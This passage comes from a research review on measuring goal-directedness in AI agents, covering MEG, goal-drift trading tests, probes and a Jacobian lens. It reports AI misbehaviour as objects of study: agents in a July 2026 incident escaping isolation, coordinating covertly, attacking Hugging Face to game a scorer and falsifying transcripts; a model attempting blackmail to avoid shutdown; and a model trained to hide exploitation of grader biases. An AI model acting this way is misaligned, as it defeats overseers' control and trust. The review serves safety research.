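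A model might also do worse on a big task because the conversation gets long. To check, the experimenters led the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its skills allowed.

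The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also mostly matched their persistence in a different test, where a tower of blocks kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is decent evidence that the score reflects something about the model rather than a quirk of one task, although every test used the same blocks environment. Everitt and colleagues would like hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains.

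The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on big ones. If a model also makes little effort when estimating a single block, its recorded errors will be too large, the estimate of its ability will be too low, and its goal-directedness score will be too high. The team also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but could not evaluate them systematically because they often made up the environment's replies. No results from these tests on newer models seem to have been published. The existing results are therefore weak evidence of how hard a 2026 frontier agent tries.

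### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent supposedly wants it. MEG measures how much better we can predict the agent's actions by assuming it pursues this utility function than by guessing at random.

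An agent can pursue a goal without being perfect at it, so the hypothesis needs a setting for reliability, β. For a single decision, it predicts that an agent in situation s takes action d with probability

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · u(d, s)),

where u(d, s) is the average utility that follows from the action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success, so the hypothesis assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. MEG uses whichever β predicts best:

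MEG = max_β E[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the agent really does. Over a series of decisions, the terms add up.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model of a mouse that wants cheese also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits, against −1 bit for a random guess, so MEG is 0.28 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 nats.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum with two actions.

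A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative. Similarly, a friend who always lies about coin flips is as informative as one who always tells the truth. In this symmetrical example, MEG equals the mutual information between the side the cheese is on and the mouse's move, so it is both a behavioural test and an information measure. Unlike measures such as predictive information, MEG needs a candidate goal. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for wanting cheese, but a full bit for wanting to be on the left.

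Unlike Everitt and colleagues' measure, MEG also doesn't distinguish effort from skill. Suppose one mouse always tries for the cheese but stumbles the wrong way on a fifth of its attempts, while another could get it every time but doesn't always try. If both move towards the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.28 bits for both, whereas Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the first mouse 1 and the second 0.6. Tom Everitt worked on both measures, and the later paper criticises approaches like MEG for failing to separate goal-directedness from capability.

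When the agent's goal is unknown, MEG can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The tester still has to choose which features of the world those functions can depend on. MacDermott and colleagues tested this search in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best possible behaviour each time. The scores below use natural logarithms and add up over many moves.

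| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG from the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The search kept finding high scores because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its path better. The search only guarantees a lower bound, so it can miss the best candidate, as it did in the first row, where it scored lower than the true reward.

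In another experiment, the agent took a random action 10% of the time. MEG for the true reward was only 2.4, while the search found a utility function that scored 26.1. A high score from the search shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but that goal may not be the one that produced it.

One of their theorems is encouraging for early warning. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. A tester looking for a long-term plan therefore doesn't have to wait for it to play out.

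MEG may be hard to apply to a frontier agent because it requires running alternative behaviours in the agent's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the computation may become intractable in complex settings. Scoring a language model on the text it outputs would also be pointless, because any fixed behaviour looks perfectly aimed at producing itself, like the mouse that always goes left. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, which would take it beyond behaviour alone.

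### Does the agent stick to its goal?

Pursuing a long-term goal means sticking to it despite temptations, as someone saving for a house must do for years. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this persistence in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. They used the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to instruct the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They set up the stocks so that buying for one goal meant buying against the other.

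They then pressured the agent with emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rivals doing better, though never with a direct order to change its goal. If it strayed from its goal, it received praise. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when there was no pressure, minus the same share under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

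All four models drifted when the prompt stated the goal plainly. After 30 simulated quarters, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and switch back when the fund reached a target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs. Its one notable failure was keeping profitable stocks it should have sold, in the hardest condition, which combined 64 quarters of pursuing profits with added pressure. It scored 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without any pressure.

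Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents were copying their own past behaviour. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's responses with gibberish, drift grew with the number of gibberish responses, although they consider this evidence only suggestive. Copying could also explain the good scores, since an agent that buys clean stocks for 30 quarters may be pursuing a goal or just repeating what it did in the first quarter. The switching test is better at telling these apart, because an agent that repeats its earlier behaviour will get the wrong answer.

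Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well that Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare future frontier models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a modified version on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the trading experiments. Most models recovered much better in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, so a drift score from one environment doesn't reliably predict drift in another.

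Drift can also have more than one cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has dropped its goal from one that has kept the goal but lost track of which object the goal concerns, and argues that a single drift score can't separate the two. In Menon and colleagues' longer switching tests, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. The researchers count this as drift, although these agents had clearly not forgotten what they were supposed to do.

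Menon and colleagues point out that reducing goal drift also removes a protection, because an agent that loses track of its goals will lose track of a deceptive one too. An agent that holds on to its goals may also be harder to correct. A drift score that falls from one checkpoint to the next would therefore be a behavioural sign of growing goal-directedness, though most developers would see it as an improvement.

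### Goals nobody listed and agents too weak to reach them

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right goal. The block and trading tests covered only assigned goals, so neither would reveal an unassigned one. Commenting on the interim report, one reader called prompted goals reasonable to study but doubted that they should be a priority.

Searching over utility functions helps only if the tester has included the right features of the world. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be misleadingly low for an agent strongly directed towards something the tester did not measure. The representation measure R has the same weakness, so it is no better than behavioural tests in this respect.

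Two different goals can also produce identical behaviour throughout a test. An agent whose goal is to finish its work will behave the same way as one whose goal is to appear to have finished, until appearing to have finished becomes easier than doing the work.

An agent may also have worrying inclinations but be too weak to act on them. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents for what it calls blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a task even when it is not feasible or safe. On average, the agents showed the intention to do so in 80.8% of cases, but two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, followed through in only 21.1% and 17.7%. The paper attributes these low figures to limited capability rather than better alignment, although the two models look safe if only completed actions are counted.

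This is a serious problem for an alarm that tracks behaviour across checkpoints. As a weak agent becomes more capable through training, it will complete more harmful actions even if its inclinations stay the same. The alarm would then signal a change of goals when only skill had changed. Everitt and colleagues' ratio is designed to correct for this, but it works best on tasks that split neatly into separately testable skills, and few real jobs do.

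### When the first clear sign is the damage

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how late clear behavioural evidence can arrive. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. Some recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

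Behaviour did change before the attack. Redwood Research notes that, according to an OpenAI presentation, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, roughly two months earlier. That is a longer lead time than the trait monitor for emergent misalignment gave. But these early signs did not prevent the attack. Agents passing notes could be a curiosity, a fault in the test set-up or the start of something dangerous, and only the break-in settled which it was.

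Even the break-in did not make the agents' motive clear. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed OpenAI's initial report that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR later concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Either motive could explain the break-in, so the investigators drew on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. But the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and there was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

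A flaw in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible. They could not pass by doing the work, so they looked for a way to trick the scorer. The flaw was in effect an accidental behavioural test. An agent that wants to solve a task and one that wants to pass usually act the same way if the task is solvable, but if it is impossible, an honest agent gives up and reports failure. Developers could set impossible tasks on purpose at every checkpoint, in a properly sealed environment, and count how many agents start to cheat. This would probably give more warning than waiting for an incident, provided the agents don't recognise the test. Such a test would still only distinguish between goals that somebody had thought to set against each other, which is why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for examining an agent's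 internal representations as well.

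## The case for reading goals from a model's activations

How a developer should respond to an alarm depends on what the agent is after. If a coding agent has become more determined to fix the bugs that users report, the developer will carry on training. If it has become more determined to find out how its work is scored, the developer should stop and review the recent training data. The developer can't choose between these responses using an integration score or an R that rises by the same amount in both cases.

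The agent's behaviour may not help either until a situation comes up in which the two goals would lead to different actions. But if the network stores information about its goal, a researcher may be able to read it from the activations without waiting for that situation. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from a model's activations.

### How a probe works

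Suppose you want to know whether an agent in a maze keeps track of which side the exit is on. You show the model a few thousand mazes, half with the exit on the left and half with it on the right. For each maze you record the activations at one layer and one point in the text, and label them "left" or "right". The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

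P(left | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe's answers match the labels as often as possible, while the model itself stays as it was. You then test the probe on mazes that were not in its training set. If it is right 90% of the time, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the side of the exit.

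A larger probe, with its own layer between the activations and the answer, can find information that the model stores in a more complex form. But a large enough probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, a big network trained on photographs of mazes would learn to find the exit even though no route is marked on them. Researchers therefore keep probes small and check whether bigger ones do suspiciously well.

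A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. For example, a maze agent's activations will contain information about the exit simply because the exit appears in the text it has just processed. To show that the agent uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the agent changes course.

### An agent looking for the goal square

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, combines probes with behavioural tests of the same agent. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an openly released reasoning model from OpenAI. It received a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

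The agent could see the whole grid. When Arghal and colleagues hid the squares it had not yet come near, the agent doubled back for no reason and headed into dead ends it had already seen. The much stronger GPT-5.1 did the same. They dropped that version because they could not tell poor skill from a lack of goal-directedness.

The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to dense mazes. The researchers compared the agent's moves with the optimal moves from a standard path-finding algorithm. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in the densest mazes. You would expect this pattern from an agent trying to reach the goal with limited skill.

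They then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start with the goal. A model that relied on a habit, such as heading for the bottom right corner, would do worse on some of the altered grids. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of the performance measures changed significantly.

The agent sometimes picked up keys it did not need. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent fetched the key to open it every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in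 matching grids with no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The instructions for these grids also explained that keys open doors, which may have made the key more attractive. The agent's occasional pursuit of a useless key is a small, harmless example of a goal that nobody assigned. The behavioural test revealed it only because the researchers had put the key there and knew that it was useless.

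### Reading the map and the plan

To find out what the agent had stored about a grid, the researchers recorded activations just before and just after the model reasoned about its move. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to classify the square as wall, open, agent, goal or outside the grid. Applying the probe to every square produces what they call a cognitive map, which they treat as the agent's beliefs about where things are.

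On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got only 39% of the squares right, while a probe with one hidden layer got 76%. Depending on grid size, the probe found between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, but its map was imprecise because it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It recovered the walls less well. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move.

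The "goal" in this map is just the square marked G in the prompt. Finding it in the activations shows that the model tracks a fact about the grid, but doesn't show what the agent is trying to do. The probe also had no label for keys, so it could not have detected the attraction to them that the behavioural test found.

A second probe tested for plans by predicting the agent's next ten moves all at once. If it had predicted them one at a time, it could have relied on an agent moving right to keep moving right, and its success would have shown little about the model. From activations recorded after reasoning, the best version predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% from activations recorded before reasoning and 25% for random guessing.

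The earlier activations worked better for longer sequences. They predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%, compared with about 0.1% and 0.006% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues think the model starts with a rough picture of the grid and a longer route, and that reasoning narrows this down to the next move.

They also varied the size of the plan probe. The largest version did not do consistently better than the smaller ones, which is some evidence that the probe was not working out the route itself. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because routes through a grid often run straight for several squares. The activations also need not contain a plan, because a probe could predict several moves from the rough positions of the agent and the goal alone, and the first probe suggests the activations hold those positions.

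### Mistaken or aimless?

An agent that moves the wrong way may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. The map decoded from its activations offers a way to tell which. Suppose the goal is straight to the right and the agent moves down, which is an error on the true grid. If the decoded map has the goal one row lower, moving down was sensible and the agent was mistaken about the goal's location. If the agent were aimless, its errors would generally not make sense on the decoded map either.

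Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. This share ranged from 37% in the densest mazes to 88% in grids with few walls. They infer that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' tests of separate skills, decoding beliefs could also work for tasks that don't split neatly into skills.

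However, the agent's moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. If the agent were acting on the map that the probe recovered, its moves should have fitted that map better. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map may have done worse because they reduced each blurry map to a single agent square and a single goal square. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did.

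But allowing more candidates makes more moves count as correct, so it would also raise a random agent's score. The 58% figure has a similar weakness because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good, so some random errors will look right on an inaccurate map. Both figures would be easier to interpret alongside a random agent's scores.

The researchers also tested whether the agent uses the activations in which the probes found this information. They took pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, with no move optimal in both. Then they copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the copied activations carry the goal's position and the agent relies on them, its move should change.

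Patching one layer at a time changed the move in none of 456 runs, even though some patches were at the exact places where the probes had read the map. Patching every layer at once did change the move, but at the part of the text that describes the grid, this is close to showing the model the other grid. The probes found information that the model has, but the experiment did not show that the agent uses it, in the form the probes read, to choose its moves.

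### Using sparse rewards as a label

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a classifier for goal-directedness itself. No collection of networks has reliable labels for goal-directedness, so Xu and Rivera used the reward that had produced each network as a stand-in.

A dense reward gives feedback on nearly every step, like a tutor who marks each line of a proof. A sparse reward gives feedback in only a few situations, like an exam with one mark for the final answer. An agent with a sparse reward has to look many steps ahead to earn anything. Xu and Rivera therefore count a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) as more goal-directed if it looks like the product of a sparse reward, although whether sparse rewards really lead to goals is open to dispute. They train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each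 kind of reward. If it gives a new policy probability p of having come from a sparse reward, the policy's score is

G = p / (1 − p).

A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, and one that the classifier can't place either way scores 1.

In toy environments with ten states, simple classifiers could tell policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones, but they could not tell policies optimal for sparse rewards from those optimal for dense ones. A more elaborate classifier could make the second distinction in a simulated taxi game. But when Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 of the taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops, the classifier's score stayed roughly the same when it should have fallen. The classifier seems to have learned something simpler, such as how often the taxi stays where it is. Xu and Rivera call their tests of whether these classifiers generalise inconclusive.

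Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned one copy on worked maths problems with the usual correction at every token, and another with a correction at only one random token per solution. They trained a classifier on the activations of the two copies, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It rated the models corrected at one token per solution as the most sparse, those corrected at ten tokens next, and those corrected at every token last. Its accuracy was above 70% for the dense models. It also labelled a model trained on preferences between pairs of answers as sparse about 66% of the time, a result they describe as tentative.

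The two copies of Llama were very different from a goal-directed frontier agent. Both learned to imitate written solutions, without acting in an environment or earning a reward for an outcome. The one-token copy also received far less correction, so the classifier may have detected how much fine-tuning had changed each model. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up general quirks of their fine-tuning process.

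### Words that a model is ready to say

A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has those for a goal they haven't thought of. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that does without them, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word or word-piece in a model's vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either now or later in the text. To do this, it calculates how a tiny change at layer ℓ would affect the model's final layer, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

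J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

where h_ℓ and h_final are the activations at the two layers. Multiplying a set of activations by this matrix, and then by the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into words, gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say.

The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

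Changing activations along the lens's directions alters the model's behavior, unlike the single-layer patches in the grid experiment. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer as its sport, the Anthropic researchers swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one, and the model answered "rugby". In a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional", before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for words that suggested a test, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180.

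They then tried the lens on a model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden objective. Training had taught this model that the automatic graders used to train AI models have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. It had also taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of the model's answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective.

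This result comes closest to what a developer would want from an alarm, because it gives a hint of the model's goal on prompts where its behaviour looks normal. But the researchers already knew the objective, so they knew which two words to count. Many of the other words were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat", and someone who didn't know the objective might have missed the two that mattered.

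A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to one another. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud", and the researchers concluded that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. The same two words appeared in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, where the researchers took them as a sign of the model's own deceptive intent. Both interpretations are plausible, but both depend on knowing the situation.

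The researchers also note that the lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and that a behaviour the model has practised enough may not show up in it at all. They do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring on its own.

### Following a reading through training

The experiment on the cheating model comes closest in this work to following a goal reading through training. The Anthropic researchers compared four versions of the model. The first had only ordinary fine-tuning. The second had also trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, the third had also learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and the fourth had received safety training after that. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten. At the position with the strongest signal,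 the first version had essentially none of these words, the second had many, and the third had more. The count fell partway back in the fourth.

The words appeared before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat, but they may not be an early warning. The second version had just trained on documents about cheating, so the words may reflect what it had read rather than what it was disposed to do. To find out, researchers would need a model that trained on the same documents and then went through reinforcement learning without starting to cheat. Four versions are also too few to show when within a stage the words appeared.

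The other studies show even less of a trend over training. Arghal and colleagues probed one finished model. Xu and Rivera compared separately trained copies, though they report that their classifier's accuracy improved with the number of training steps. The Anthropic researchers also compared a model before and after post-training, and found that the later version reacted sooner. As each version processed a user's message that mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the lens showed "dangerous" for the finished model and "pain" at the same point for the earlier one. The monitor for emergent misalignment did follow activations through training, but it tracked traits rather than goals.

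Using the same probe across checkpoints is difficult because training also changes how a network stores information. For example, a network with only two activations might store "exit on the left" as (1, 0) and "exit on the right" as (−1, 0) at the first checkpoint. A probe with weights (1, 0) then gives scores of +1 and −1 and is always right. By the next checkpoint, training has rotated this arrangement by 60 degrees and the later layers have adapted, so the agent behaves exactly as before. The probe's scores are now +0.5 and −0.5, and the information seems to have faded. After a rotation of 90 degrees both scores are zero, and after 180 degrees the probe is always wrong.

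A developer can retrain the probe at every checkpoint, which means collecting fresh activations each time. This solves the problem of rotation but not of a new goal, because a probe with the labels "left" and "right" will still output one of them even if the agent is now heading for a key instead of the exit. A developer can also recompute the Jacobian lens from each checkpoint's parameters without labels, but somebody still has to interpret the words it produces.

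R stays the same under any rotation of the internal states, because mutual information depends only on how well one thing predicts another. Φ and the synergy between attention heads may change, because they depend on how the network is divided into parts, and a rotation can move information between parts.

| | Probe | Jacobian lens | Information measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
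| Hypothesis about the goal | Needed to choose the labels | Needed to interpret the words | Not needed, though R requires a choice of features of the world |
| Output | Which of the labelled options fits best | A ranked list of words | An amount of information, with no content |
| If the network stores the same goal differently | May fail until retrained | Needs recomputing | R stays the same, Φ may change |

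A developer could first use an information measure to find the checkpoints where something has changed, then use the lens and a set of probes to find out what. This approach would miss any goal that formed without changing the information measure.

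## The doubt that goal-directedness can be measured at all

Information measures, behavioural tests and probes all depend on the assumption that an agent has some degree of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure it objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a researcher's formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. If they are right, a rising score could show only that one way of describing the agent fits better than it used to, not that the agent is becoming goal-directed.

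### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better you can predict an agent's moves by assuming that it wants something. They take the example of a mouse that chooses between left and right, and remove the cheese. Every route is then equally good, because none leads to cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. They conclude that MEG's definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

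The formula doesn't quite give that result. Without cheese, the mouse gets the same utility u whatever it does. For any reliability setting β, the model of a cheese-seeking mouse therefore gives "left" a probability of

exp(βu) / (exp(βu) + exp(βu)) = 1/2.

This is the same as a random guess, so MEG is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/2) = 0. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero for any outcome the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer in a footnote that zero is the highest score possible in this maze, and that all mice are therefore equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This answer is weak because MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for the goal, not as proof that the goal is absent.

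The example still shows a problem with using the score as an alarm. A mouse that wants cheese scores zero while the maze has none, and its score jumps when someone adds cheese, though the mouse hasn't changed. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that wants to block administrator access to the server holding its weights. A model with that goal would score zero for it in any test environment without such a server.

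In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the analyst records only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every mouse scores zero. If the analyst also records which side it fell in from, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit, the maximum. The objection succeeds here because the same behavior gets a different score when only the choice of variables changes.

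### Which goal, and where is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that, outside toy examples, anyone can define goals precisely enough to tell similar ones apart. A tennis player, for instance, may want to win the match, or to win it within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

They raise the same difficulty for Xu and Rivera's classifier, which treats traces of sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifier learns from examples, but without an exact criterion for having a goal, nobody can check whether it generalises correctly to new systems. Sparsity can also depend on how the task is described. A tennis player rewarded for winning the match gets one reward at the end, while a player rewarded for each point won gets dozens, yet the two may play in much the same way.

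Different networks may also pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no unique signature inside a network, though they acknowledge that the probes' limitations may explain the failure. These networks are very different from an agent with goals, since they only sorted points into two classes. Xu and Rivera also read activations, not raw weights. An alarm compares checkpoints of one model, and a signature could be stable across those checkpoints even if other networks don't share it.

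Part of the goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse could learn to search for anything yellow and reliably find cheese without storing anything about cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that mice keep track of their progress through a task, as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. This is a bigger problem for a probe that looks for the goal than for the representation measure R, which would count a memory of progress as long as someone had included progress among the features of the world.

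MEG also becomes hard to compute when agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor nose, and the rival may be reasoning about it in the same way. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, so the usual way of calculating its probabilities fails. Breaking the problem into smaller games helps, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

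Interaction matters for frontier agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The loop is less of an obstacle with saved checkpoints, though, because every agent's parameters stay fixed during a test. A tester can score one agent at a time and treat the others as part of its environment. This could still miss an outcome that the group produces but no single agent seems to aim at.

Rajcic and Søgaard would study how goal-directedness arises instead of scoring it. They propose realistic simulations in which several agents act on a shared environment while researchers watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This approach doesn't assume that an agent has a goal inside it. They concede that simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for agents. A simulation is also a behavioural test, so it can only reveal behaviour that has already appeared. Somebody also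 still has to decide what an agent is persisting at.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the observer part of the calculation. The observer can describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which tries to achieve something. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when it's cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the target". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

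The observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal odds, then updates on the behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of that behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer has in mind, and M_d is the same for devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each agent they considered had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while the devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles, its path was much more probable under the device description.

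In one test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. A lower number in the table means a better explanation of the path.

| Description | −ln(probability of the path) |
|---|---|
| A device | 64.5 |
| An agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |
| An agent that keeps one goal | 92.1 |

An observer who allows the triangle's goals to change will conclude that it is an agent, at odds of about 700 trillion to one, but will conclude that it is a device, at about a trillion to one, if they consider only fixed goals.

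This supports Rajcic and Søgaard less than it appears to, because the two observers disagree so strongly only because one of them gave goal-switching zero probability. Had that observer given it a 1% chance, the same path would have favoured the agent by trillions to one. Observers who give each other's hypotheses some probability will therefore often agree once they have seen enough evidence. The observer's assumptions are most harmful when every observer has left out the right hypothesis, as they would if the agent had an unassigned goal that nobody had thought of.

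### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the system's boundary, which Orseau and colleagues assume everyone agrees on, is a choice. The paper starts from a common account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. It argues that each condition depends on a decision by the observer, and that these decisions together make up a reference frame.

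| What the observer decides | How the answer can change |
|---|---|
| Where the system ends | A network's early layers can be part of the agent, or part of the world that feeds it information |
| Which causal variables to use | A system can be the source of its actions under one set of variables and not under another |
| What counts as pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°" |
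| What counts as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work. They show that judging whether a system has agency requires choices, but not that all choices are equally good.

Better measures can also remove some of the dependence on how a system is described. An earlier method by Kenton and colleagues looks for agents in causal diagrams. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if you draw the mouse and its cheese in two equivalent ways, this method finds an agent in only one of the drawings, while MEG gives both the same score.

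### The same checkpoint in a different frame

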